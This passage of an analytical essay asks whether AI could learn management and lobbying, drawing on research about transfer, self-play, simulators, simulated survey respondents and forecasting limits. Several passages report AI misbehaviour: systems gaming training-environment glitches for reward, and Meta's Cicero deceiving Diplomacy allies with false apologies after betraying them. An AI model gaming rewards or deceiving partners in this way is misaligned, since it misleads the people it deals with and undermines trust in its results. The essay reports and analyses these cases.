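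One reader objected that the distinction matters less than Byrnes thinks, because an AI ends up able to do the work whether it learns on the job or builds its own training environments. Byrnes answered that collecting the files of hundreds of restaurants is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible. That seems right, and it resembles Reed's point about missing records. Other readers doubted that the brain's method is simple enough for anyone to discover soon. Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the cortex works, despite decades of research, so his view is little help in predicting when such an AI might arrive.

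Byrnes is also convinced that language models will never be able to found and run a billion-dollar company by themselves. In early 2026 he said that they struggle more the further a task takes them from their training data. The new ideas in that autumn's mathematical proofs are evidence against a strong version of this claim. But his deeper doubt is whether a language model can spend months or years building new ideas on top of its own earlier ones without retraining, which a single proof does not test. A chief executive has to do something similar, on a smaller scale, as she learns how a particular company works.

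### What training on mathematics does to other skills

Researchers can measure transfer directly in language models by training a pretrained model further on mathematics alone and comparing its scores on other subjects before and after.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models and found that, for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. To find out why, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and another learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. The scores below are percentages.

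| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

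Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every other skill in the table, though the gain in following instructions was tiny. Imitation made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. The large gain in planning, which seems the most promising result for an AI executive, may be misleading, because both kinds of training raised the score by a similar amount from a very low start. The model may mainly have learned to give its answers in the form the test required.

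Other experiments with reinforcement learning found less carryover. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but barely changed programming and science scores at every model size tested. The largest models, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at one type of logic puzzle. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tracked a model as it trained on mathematics. After 100 steps, its scores had risen 1.74 percentage points in mathematics and fallen 0.31 points in other areas, and the gap widened with further training.

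Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such conflicting results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They gave Qwen3-14B and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 the same 48,000 mathematics problems and about 1.6 million attempts each. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. On a puzzle called BoxNet, for example, Qwen's first-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell.

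Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model chooses each of the strategies it already has. Let $p_0$ be the probabilities with which it chose them before training. Let $S$ be the strategies that the training favours for a new problem, and $V$ the strategies that would actually work on it. In a simplified model of thorough training, the chance that the AI picks a strategy that works becomes

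$$p(V)=\frac{p_0(S\cap V)}{p_0(S)}.$$

Training an AI on mathematics can make it better at one part of a manager's job and useless at another. Suppose the head of sales objects to a plan. Before training, the AI would recalculate the profits 50% of the time, run a small trial 20% of the time, and talk to her in private 30% of the time. Suppose also that after training it never chooses the talk, and that the ratio between the other two stays the same. If only the calculation would work, the AI's chance of choosing correctly rises from 50% to 50/70, or 71%. If either the trial or the talk would work, its chance falls from 50% to 20/70, or 29%. If only the talk would work, its chance falls from 30% to zero.

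The formula assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot represent the discovery of a new one. Cheng and colleagues found that the average number of strategies Qwen used on a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, though the original model may have already used others on rare occasions.

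Transfer also seems to depend on what is in a model's pretraining data. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects helped most with mathematics, programming and science. Logic, simulation and table reading, which are scarcer in pretraining data, improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. Pretraining data includes a great deal about business and politics, which might favour transfer, but most of it is the commentary that Reed complains about.

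This last result gives some support to both Reed and Davidson. As Reed would expect, the trained skill did not carry over much to logic or tables. But the same kind of training worked on those subjects once the model could practise them, which fits Davidson's claim that learning methods transfer better than the skills learned with them. However, the researchers had problems with known answers in each subject, and nobody has a comparable set for hiring or lobbying. The experiments also used models much smaller than the leading ones and tested them on questions that a computer could mark. They provide little evidence about whether a model that improves at algebra also gets better at keeping a supplier loyal.

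### A test that both sides accept

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discussed what evidence would change their minds. Narayanan believes the outside world limits the speed of AI development, because much of the learning has to happen in real organisations doing real tasks. Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, feared that companies might avoid most of that learning by training AI on games, code and simulations. They agreed that if skill gained in such settings carried over well to messy, open-ended tasks, it would be strong evidence against the speed limit.

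As an example of successful transfer, Cotra said that ten million attempts at various video games might reduce the number of real examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. Narayanan said he would be most convinced if someone developed a real-world ability entirely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

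Narayanan had also been trying a much smaller test, playing rock-paper-scissors with each new model and letting it go first. He won every time, and when he asked how, a model might answer that he must be good at reading robot minds. That answer overlooked the fact that taking turns in a chat ruins a game that requires both players to move at once. A later model, o3-mini, recognized that he was choosing his moves to beat it but still misinterpreted the turns. Those models are long out of date, and developers can easily train away this particular mistake. He guessed that better reasoning would not, in general, make up for a poor grasp of context, but said that experimental evidence could persuade him otherwise.

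Business success would be hard to use as a measure of whether skills carry over, because it also depends on the competition. Narayanan asked how an AI could have an edge in running a company if every rival could use a copy of it. Cotra accepted that the standard for competing would keep rising, but pointed out that people might then have to leave the main decisions to AI to keep up. A fairer test would compare an AI that had never practised management with one that had, in similar firms and against similar rivals.

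Even that comparison would require knowing what the first AI had practised. If a new model is excellent at negotiating with suppliers, it may have transferred the skill from mathematics and games, or its developer may have bought 500 training environments about negotiation. Cotra looked for good measurements of how quickly models learn something new, but found it hard to confirm that a model did not already know it. One experiment gave a model a phrasebook for a language absent from its training data, but she found the result unsatisfying because the model did not become fluent. For most tasks, outsiders cannot tell what was missing from the training data, because AI companies do not publish it.

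## Whether practice in simulation can replace practice in the world

If skill at mathematics does not reliably carry over to management, an AI could practise management directly in a simulated company. A simulated year can pass in seconds, and a firm that goes bankrupt can start again at once. Board games provide the best evidence that practice in simulation can take a system from no skill to beating every human.

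### How AlphaZero learned by playing itself

In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned this way. AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The network starts with random internal numbers, so both outputs are useless at first. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations from the current position, favouring moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried. The more it has explored a move, the more likely it is to play it. The finished game is scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training brings the network's estimate closer to that score and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices.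 The search usually plays better than the network's first guess, so the network improves by learning to imitate it, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. In a final 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

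Self-play can also go beyond what people know. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reproduces David Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program whose development he led. Over 40 days, the program rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which top professionals now study. Practice in a simulated company might likewise produce strategies that no executive has thought of.

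Chess has exact rules. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of them, and the program used it to work out the position after every move, recognise the end of a game and score the result. A simulated game is therefore the same as a real one. The program can also start again after a loss, and nobody can dispute who won. In business, nobody knows the exact rules by which customers respond to a price, a company can't undo building a factory that fails, and shareholders may argue for years about whether a chief executive did well or merely cut research that her successor needed.

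Secrecy and bluffing are less of an obstacle than they may seem. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at poker, even though the organisers gave them a record of all its hands at the end of each day. Noam Brown, who led the project, says in Dharna and colleagues' collection that Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 when only $100 or $200 was at stake. Professionals had associated such bets with bad players, but many now use them. However, poker's rules are as exact as those of chess.

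### How a simulator's errors grow

A simulated company would contain mistakes, and the simulation lemma limits how much they can matter. The lemma applies to an AI that, at each step, chooses an action using a rule called a policy and receives a reward between 0 and $R$. The situation then changes, partly by chance. Later rewards count for less, so a reward $t$ steps away is weighted by $g^t$, where $g$ is the discount factor. If $g$ is 0.99 and $R$ is 1, a policy can be worth at most 100, and most of that comes from roughly the next hundred steps.

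Suppose the simulator has the right rewards but slightly wrong probabilities for what happens next. Let $e$ be the largest error at any step, found by adding up the differences for all possible outcomes (the L1 distance). For example, if a customer has a 90% chance of renewing a contract and the simulator uses 90.5%, the chances of renewing and of leaving are each wrong by 0.005, so $e$ is 0.01. If $V$ is what a policy is worth in reality and $\hat V$ is what it is worth in the simulator, then

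$$|V-\hat V|\le \frac{g\,e\,R}{2(1-g)^2}.$$

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) includes an equivalent formula. With the numbers above, a 1% error at each step could make the policy's value wrong by 49.5 out of a possible 100.

This is a worst case, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved that the true worst case is milder. The usual proof lets the simulator misplace another slice of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced more than the total. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how far the real and simulated futures still overlap. Their limit, when the rewards are right, is

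$$|V-\hat V|\le R\left[\frac{1}{1-g}-\frac{1}{1-g(1-e/2)}\right],$$

which comes to about 33 in the example. They also constructed a case that reaches this limit, and it translates easily into business. Imagine a simulated firm that earns 1 every week for ever, while the real one has a 0.5% chance each week of closing for good. A month of records would probably show no difference between them, but the real firm is worth a third less.

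The planning horizon greatly affects how large the error can get. For a fixed error of 1% per step, the table shows the largest error that could result, as a share of the most a policy could be worth.

| Discount factor | Approximate horizon | Usual formula | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 49.5% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | about 500%, so no use | 83% |

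For this reason, some researchers use only short simulated runs of fewer than about ten steps, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A company could cover two and a half years in ten steps by counting each quarter as one step. But much more can happen in a quarter than in a week, so the error at each step would probably be larger.

The lemma compares the real and simulated results of one fixed policy, but an AI that trains in a simulator will choose the policy that does best there. Lobel and Parr show that this policy can do worse in the real world than the best real policy by up to twice the limit. AI systems also tend to learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, and describe how systems gain reward through glitches and omissions in their training environments. If simulated customers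 never complain about late deliveries, an AI chief executive will learn to save money by delivering late.

A simulator's accuracy also depends on who produced its data. The survey describes a version of the lemma in which the error has two parts: how badly the simulator fits its data, and how far the new policy departs from the policy that generated the data. A simulator built from human managers' records would be most reliable for an AI that managed as they did and least reliable for strategies nobody had tried, although finding such strategies is a main attraction of self-play.

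Real simulators may do much better than the worst case. Some errors cancel out, and others do not affect the decision. A simulator that overstated the profit of every plan by 30% would still rank the plans correctly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) notes that the limit is tight, so further gains have to come from training simulators differently rather than from better proofs.

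### What self-play missed in Diplomacy

Executives and lobbyists depend on cooperation, which chess and two-player poker don't require. To test self-play where cooperation matters, researchers used Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and the first to control 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit often needs support from another player's unit to succeed. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each move and can break their promises. In the "no-press" version, they cannot send messages and have to infer from the moves who is friendly.

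Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely through games against itself. They first tried a two-player version of Diplomacy, in which there is nobody to ally with. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, and its average score was 78% after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player game without messages, a player as good as the others would score one-seventh, or 14.3%. A single DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games. But a single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs, so DORA was not simply a weaker player. A DORA from one training run also did badly against six from another, scoring 7.5%, and 3.2% when the two runs were swapped.

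This is because cooperation depends on conventions. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play leads to a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Self-play offers no such guarantee when players need allies. If two players attack together, either player's unit can lead while the other's supports it, but both players must expect the same arrangement. Similarly, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but a driver who has only learned one is dangerous in a country that uses the other. More self-play would not help, because it does not reveal which conventions people use.

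Self-play can still discover cooperation. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. Programs that learned independently kept betraying each other. When researchers made each program account for how its actions would affect what the other learned, the programs found tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. But that game offers only two actions each round, whereas a Diplomacy player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders.

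Human data made a large difference. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew a program was playing but not which player it was. DORA, which was trained without human data, had an average score of 13% and ranked 32nd among the 43 participants with at least five games. Two versions of Diplodocus, a new program trained with human data, ranked first and third with averages of 27% and 26%. The margins of error were about four percentage points, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans.

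Diplodocus also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for departing from human habits. In simplified form, it maximised

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

Here $\pi$ is the set of probabilities with which a player chooses its moves, and $u(\pi)$ is the expected score. The probabilities $\tau$ come from a model that imitates human players, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from $\tau$. A large $\lambda$ makes the player imitate humans closely, while a $\lambda$ of zero makes it maximise the score alone. Diplodocus modelled other players with various values of $\lambda$ but mostly used a very small one for its own moves, so it predicted fairly human behaviour from others and exploited it. A program that only started from human play, then learned by unrestricted self-play, scored 15% against a mixed group of programs, compared with 28% or 29% for Diplodocus.

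Later in 2022 Meta's program Cicero played the full game, including the negotiations. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues had records of 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included messages between players (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Cicero predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversations, then chose its own. A language model wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed those that were nonsensical or would give too much away. Cicero entered an online league where its opponents didn't know it was a program. Over 40 games its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

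Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that it generally did not lie about its plans, but stopped writing to an ally when it was about to betray them. Afterwards it often apologised for not having seen their message in time, presumably because people in the training data had said this after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, unless Cicero used it on the same person again. Cicero took into account only how a message would affect the current turn, not the relationship over the rest of the game. A chief executive who treated suppliers this way would soon lose them.

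Since then, general-purpose language models have played the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) described the board to them in text and had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally scored higher, although 6% to 14% of their orders were invalid. In *DipLLM* (2025), a language model trained specifically for the version without messages played against Cicero and other programs. Neither study used human opponents, and much better models have appeared since.

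A modern language model would have a less extreme form of DORA's problem, because pretraining teaches it English and a great deal about how people bargain. The early experiments show that practice without human data can fail, but nobody plans to train an AI executive without it. They also show how useful records of the activity itself can be. Cicero was trained on 40,408 games with records of the players' negotiations, and no public archive contains that many takeover talks.

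Diplodocus also learned to take risks. As Germany, it built a navy and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. This usually worked because most French players did not attack. Zijlstra thought he could raise his average score by copying the plan, but he hated the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Training on millions of games rewards a high average, so one disastrous game matters little. A company's shareholders might prefer Zijlstra's attitude, because they cannot make up for a bankruptcy by running the company thousands more times.

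### Language models as voters and customers

A simulated firm needs customers and employees, and a simulated legislature needs voters. Language models can now play these parts. In the simplest method, a researcher describes a person to the model, perhaps a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, then shows it an advertisement and asks how that person would respond. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions produces an artificial opinion poll. In a more detailed version, often called a digital twin, the researcher gives the model the transcript of an interview with a real person or that person's answers to earlier surveys.

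Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built AI agents to simulate specific people, using two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer asked participants about their lives and opinions, and a language model then used each transcript to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The agents gave the same answer as the real person about 69% of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the agents were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. Agents given only demographic details were 71% as accurate. The method would be harder to use on a senator, who might not agree to a two-hour interview with an AI lobbyist or answer honestly.

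Language models can also predict how people will react to something new. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 American survey experiments with more than 105,000 participants. Each experiment measured how much a message or other change in what people read affected their answers. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate the participants, and its predictions of 476 such effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. But GPT-4 tended to overestimate the effects, so it was better at ranking messages than at estimating how much difference they would make.

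Digital twins did much worse in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), by Peng, Gui and colleagues. They ran 19 new studies on a panel of Americans and on twins built from extensive earlier data about the same people. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of the average answer.

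These results are compatible. Hewitt and colleagues predicted the average effect of a message on a large group, so individual quirks cancelled out, while Peng and colleagues compared individuals. An AI chief executive choosing between six advertisements needs to predict average effects, and a language model may already be good enough for a first selection. The lobbyist needs to know how particular people will respond, because a bill may depend on three undecided committee members. The reduced variety matters in business too. If most simulated shoppers make the same sensible choice, the AI may overlook the 3% of real shoppers who would pay double for something unusual.

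Most of the evidence also concerns answers to questions. A respondent who says she would pay $12 loses nothing if that isn't true, and has no reason to mislead the researcher. The AI's suppliers would have money at stake and a reason to bluff.

### The argument from Mises and Hayek

In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, that a government that owned every factory could not plan an economy rationally. If it could make the same goods with either more steel or more labour, it would have to compare the costs of the two methods to find out which wasted less. But steelworks and machines have no market prices if nobody buys and sells them, so the planners could not calculate those costs.

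Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices let people use the knowledge scattered among them without gathering it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Hayek later described competition as a discovery procedure because it reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know, such as what shoppers will pay for a product they have never seen.

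The economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price whenever a shortage appeared and lowering it whenever goods went unsold. This could in principle work without private owners, but the planners would still have to wait and see what people bought.

Reed applies the argument to AI training, calling it "Hayekian" while crediting Mises in a footnote. He suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not produce the practice data for some tasks, because the data depend on preferences and knowledge that the simulator lacks. In his view, these data will not exist until an AI deals with the market. He compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but his predictions are nearly worthless by about the fifth minute of play because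 he knows the rules perfectly but not what his opponents will do.

The experiments on simulated people count against the strongest version of this claim. GPT-4 predicted average reactions to messages in unpublished studies, so at least some preferences are predictable before anyone reveals them to the model. Prices are harder to predict because they depend on what people expect of one another. How much customers will pay the AI's firm depends on what rivals charge, and the rivals are trying to guess what the firm will do, so simulating each shopper well would not be enough to predict prices.

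Mises and Hayek were also objecting to plans to replace the market. An AI chief executive would work within the market and could check the price of steel every morning. Human entrepreneurs don't know in advance what customers will buy either, and some still succeed. Mises and Hayek's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could learn everything about a market before its release, but it does not show that the AI would learn slowly afterwards.

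### Who grades the practice

Practice is useful only if someone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Reed argues that AI researchers in a closed data centre, whether human or artificial, could not do this for tasks they did not yet understand. He cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects. If grading is this unreliable in programming, where a computer can run tests, it will probably be worse for persuasion. Reed asks how one version of Claude could know that it had made the next version better at becoming president, when it had only the score on a test of that skill. By Goodhart's law, once the test becomes the target, a rising score no longer shows that the skill is improving.

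Suppose the same model plays a supplier and grades the negotiation, and it wrongly predicts that suppliers give in to threats. When the AI executive makes a threat, the simulated supplier gives in and the model awards a high mark. The executive would get better at threatening people, and more practice, even a million rounds of it, would strengthen the mistake.

One reply, from Davidson's Forethought essay, is that setting hard problems and checking the answers is easier than solving them, so training can produce better data than any human could. But judging a negotiation requires seeing its results, such as whether the supplier delivers on time and signs again next year. A grader with only the transcript could catch an arithmetic error or a broken promise, but would have to guess at those results.

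### Correcting, varying and outgrowing the simulation

Davidson expects AI systems to model virtual tasks closely on real jobs, using information from the internet, from experts paid by AI companies, and from firms that already use AI. The few real tasks in his plan would partly answer Reed's objection, because even a small real-world sample can reveal that a simulator is wrong.

How much the simulation then adds depends on its quality. Suppose a firm wants to know the average amount that customers would pay for a product. It asks $n$ real customers, simulates the same customers along with a very large number of others, and uses the real answers to correct the simulated average. With the best simple correction, the variance of the estimate is

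$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(1-r^2),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real answers and $r$ is the correlation between a customer's real and simulated answers. If $r$ is 0.2, as in Peng and colleagues' study, the variance falls by only 4%, and asking 1,000 customers is as good as asking 1,042 without a simulation. If $r$ were 0.85, the same 1,000 would be worth about 3,600. The correction prevents a bad simulation from misleading the firm, but such a simulation also saves it very little.

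Training on many different simulators can help when nobody knows which one is right. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a neural network entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a cube with a robot hand. The developers kept varying features such as the size of the cube and the friction of the fingers, so the network could not rely on any single set of values. The real hand solved the cube about 60% of the time, and 20% of the time from the hardest starting positions. The network had a memory, and it seemed to adapt to the real hand. After a disturbance, it turned the cube more slowly for a while and then recovered.

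A company could vary its simulations in the same way, with customers who care more or less about price and suppliers who are more or less honest. But OpenAI's engineers knew which physical quantities mattered, even where they didn't know the values. Every version of a simulated company might leave out the same factor because nobody had thought of it. For example, existing records contain almost nothing about how a sales team behaves when its chief executive is an AI. A policy that is safe in every possible market may also be too cautious for the real one.

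Practice in a rough simulation may be enough if the AI keeps learning afterwards. Running a simulated manufacturer, as AI models have already run simulated vending businesses, could teach it to watch its cash and follow up on promises, even if the simulated customers were unrealistic. Real results would then correct its picture of the market, reducing the error $e$ in the simulation lemma. With a horizon of about 100 steps, halving $e$ from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers Lobel and Parr's limit from 33% to 20% of the maximum value.

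How quickly the error falls depends on how often the relevant event happens. A firm needs to observe roughly 14,000 customers to distinguish a renewal rate of 90% from one of 90.5% with reasonable confidence, which a large company could do in a single round of renewals. The 0.5% weekly chance of closing is much harder to detect from a firm's own history. A firm with that risk has a 59% chance of surviving its first two years, so the AI would learn very little from surviving that long. It would have to learn about the risk from firms that had already failed.

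## How far ahead a company or country can be planned for

The further ahead an AI plans with a simulator, the more the simulator's errors distort its predictions. Barak and Edelman argue that the real world similarly limits how far ahead any planner can usefully look, however clever it is. If they are right, an AI could learn everything about management and still be only slightly better at strategy than a good human chief executive.

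### Bridges and strategies

Barak and Edelman sort jobs by how soon anyone can tell whether the work is good. Engineers, programmers and scientists produce work that others can judge on its merits. A bridge has to last for decades, but engineers can test the design before they build it. Nobody can assess a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. They accept for the sake of argument that someone could build an AI able to make such strategies, but they doubt it would have much of an advantage at this. They do expect AI to be extremely useful as an engineer.

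Their main reason is that intelligence brings diminishing returns as the planning horizon lengthens. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule over a few days, but over longer periods its advantage shrinks, and they think economic forecasting works in much the same way. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between. Barak and Edelman place engineering, law and medicine in this middle range and leadership beyond it. (They also note that Swedish chief executives score lower than doctors on cognitive tests.)

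One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that scientists plan for the long term too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but it was far from obvious that it would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The same reader thought that many companies mostly want to do well next quarter and many politicians mostly want to win the next election. Both points seem right. If much of a chief executive's work is judged within three months, that part falls within the time range where Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strong.

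### Two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They chose this comparison because stories about AI taking over often set a superintelligence against people who have no AI of their own.

In the human-led firm, an AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this would increase market share. The chief executive can check the reasoning, make the decision and see whether market share rises. An AI chief executive would have a large advantage only if it could find strategies that no adviser could explain this way. A chess program, for example, may sacrifice its queen based on an enormous number of possible continuations that can't be summarized in a short explanation. A board that accepted such a strategy would have to follow it for years without any measurable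 sign of progress. Barak and Edelman think such elaborate strategies rarely work outside games because the world is too unpredictable, so the human-led firm would lose little by doing without them.

They also consider an AI with superhuman intuition, which makes excellent decisions it can't explain. They saw no evidence for this in the successes of deep learning up to 2022. They think a great executive's intuition is mostly about which metric to prioritize, such as market share over short-term profit.

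Another reader pointed out that an AI needs to find only one unfathomable strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. The logic is right, but the AI would also have to tell that strategy apart from all the others that only looked good, and it could not test them by living through the same decade once with each.

The comparison has a weakness that Barak and Edelman partly acknowledge in a footnote about chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would have nothing to contribute. Something similar could happen in business. If the AI adviser were nearly always right, a chief executive who overruled it would usually make things worse, and the firm would lose time whenever it waited for her approval.

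### Why better data buys little time

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Chaos theory explains why approximate knowledge would not allow an approximate version of this. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by $\delta$ and errors grow at a rate $\lambda$, so that after a time $t$ the error is $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. The forecast stops being useful once the error reaches $\Delta$, the most that the forecaster can tolerate. This happens after roughly

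$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Because of the logarithm, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only $\ln(1000)/\lambda$, or $6.9/\lambda$, to the horizon.

Suppose errors in a firm's picture of its market double every month, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.69 per month. If the firm starts with an error of 1% and can tolerate 20%, its forecast stays usable for a little over four months. An AI with data a thousand times as precise could forecast about ten months further. To forecast ten years ahead, it would have to start with an error of about one part in $10^{37}$. No amount of market research could achieve this, and quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can measure even a single atom.

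Weather simulations reach this limit after about ten days, when they become less accurate than the historical average for the place and date. Barak and Edelman claim only that companies are similarly sensitive to small differences, not that they meet the formal definition of chaos. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for a company, and it probably varies a lot between companies. A fashion brand's forecasts might be useless within a season, while a water utility can predict demand years ahead.

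Chaotic systems are also predictable in some ways. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Chicago on a given day next July, but July will be warmer than January. An insurer relies on similar averages without knowing whose house will burn down. But averages can also shift unpredictably, such as when a new technology changes what customers want.

The lobbyist may face a similar problem in predicting individual people. Single neurons can behave chaotically under some conditions, but nobody knows whether this makes a whole person's behaviour unpredictable in ways that matter. If it does, even a superintelligence could not predict what a legislator would say in a meeting six months from now, or plan an elaborate manipulation that depended on it.

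### Steering instead of predicting

An expert pinball player can't predict the ball's path for long, but she keeps it where her flippers can reach it and avoids the parts of the table where she would lose control. An AI running a company could similarly steer away from situations it couldn't control, and it would need to predict only as far as its next chance to correct course. If errors double every month but the AI corrects them every week, they grow by only 19% between corrections. The corrections might not have to be large, because a system that is sensitive to small errors also responds to small interventions.

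Good managers already work this way. They revise a plan when sales fall short, and they prefer commitments they can get out of. The reply therefore seriously weakens the view of strategy as a ten-year forecast. It also suggests that an AI would have an advantage Barak and Edelman overlook, because it could review every sales figure each hour while a human chief executive reads a weekly summary.

But an AI that steers a company or country must stay in constant contact with it, because a single nudge left uncorrected will soon have unintended effects. In a market, other people are steering too. If the AI cuts its price to win a customer, even a rival of ordinary intelligence can cut its own price the same afternoon. Some decisions also can't be corrected later. Planning a factory that takes five years to build requires either a forecast at least five years long or a design that can be adapted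 to make something else.

### Dead ends

Barak and Edelman's other mechanism is that an AI trained by reinforcement learning has almost nothing to learn from if it almost never reaches the reward. Suppose the reward comes only at the end of a plan, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of completing a 100-step plan is then $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. For a 200-step plan it is about one in 28,000. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2% of the time. Under these assumptions, plans longer than 76 steps fall below that level.

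This part of the essay is the most out of date. In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to make language models much better at mathematics and programming. At the end of 2025 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a human expert nearly five hours, and today's models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 completed the video game *Pokémon Red* in about 112,000 steps. If each step had carried even a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a dead end, its chance of finishing would have been about 1 in 73,000.

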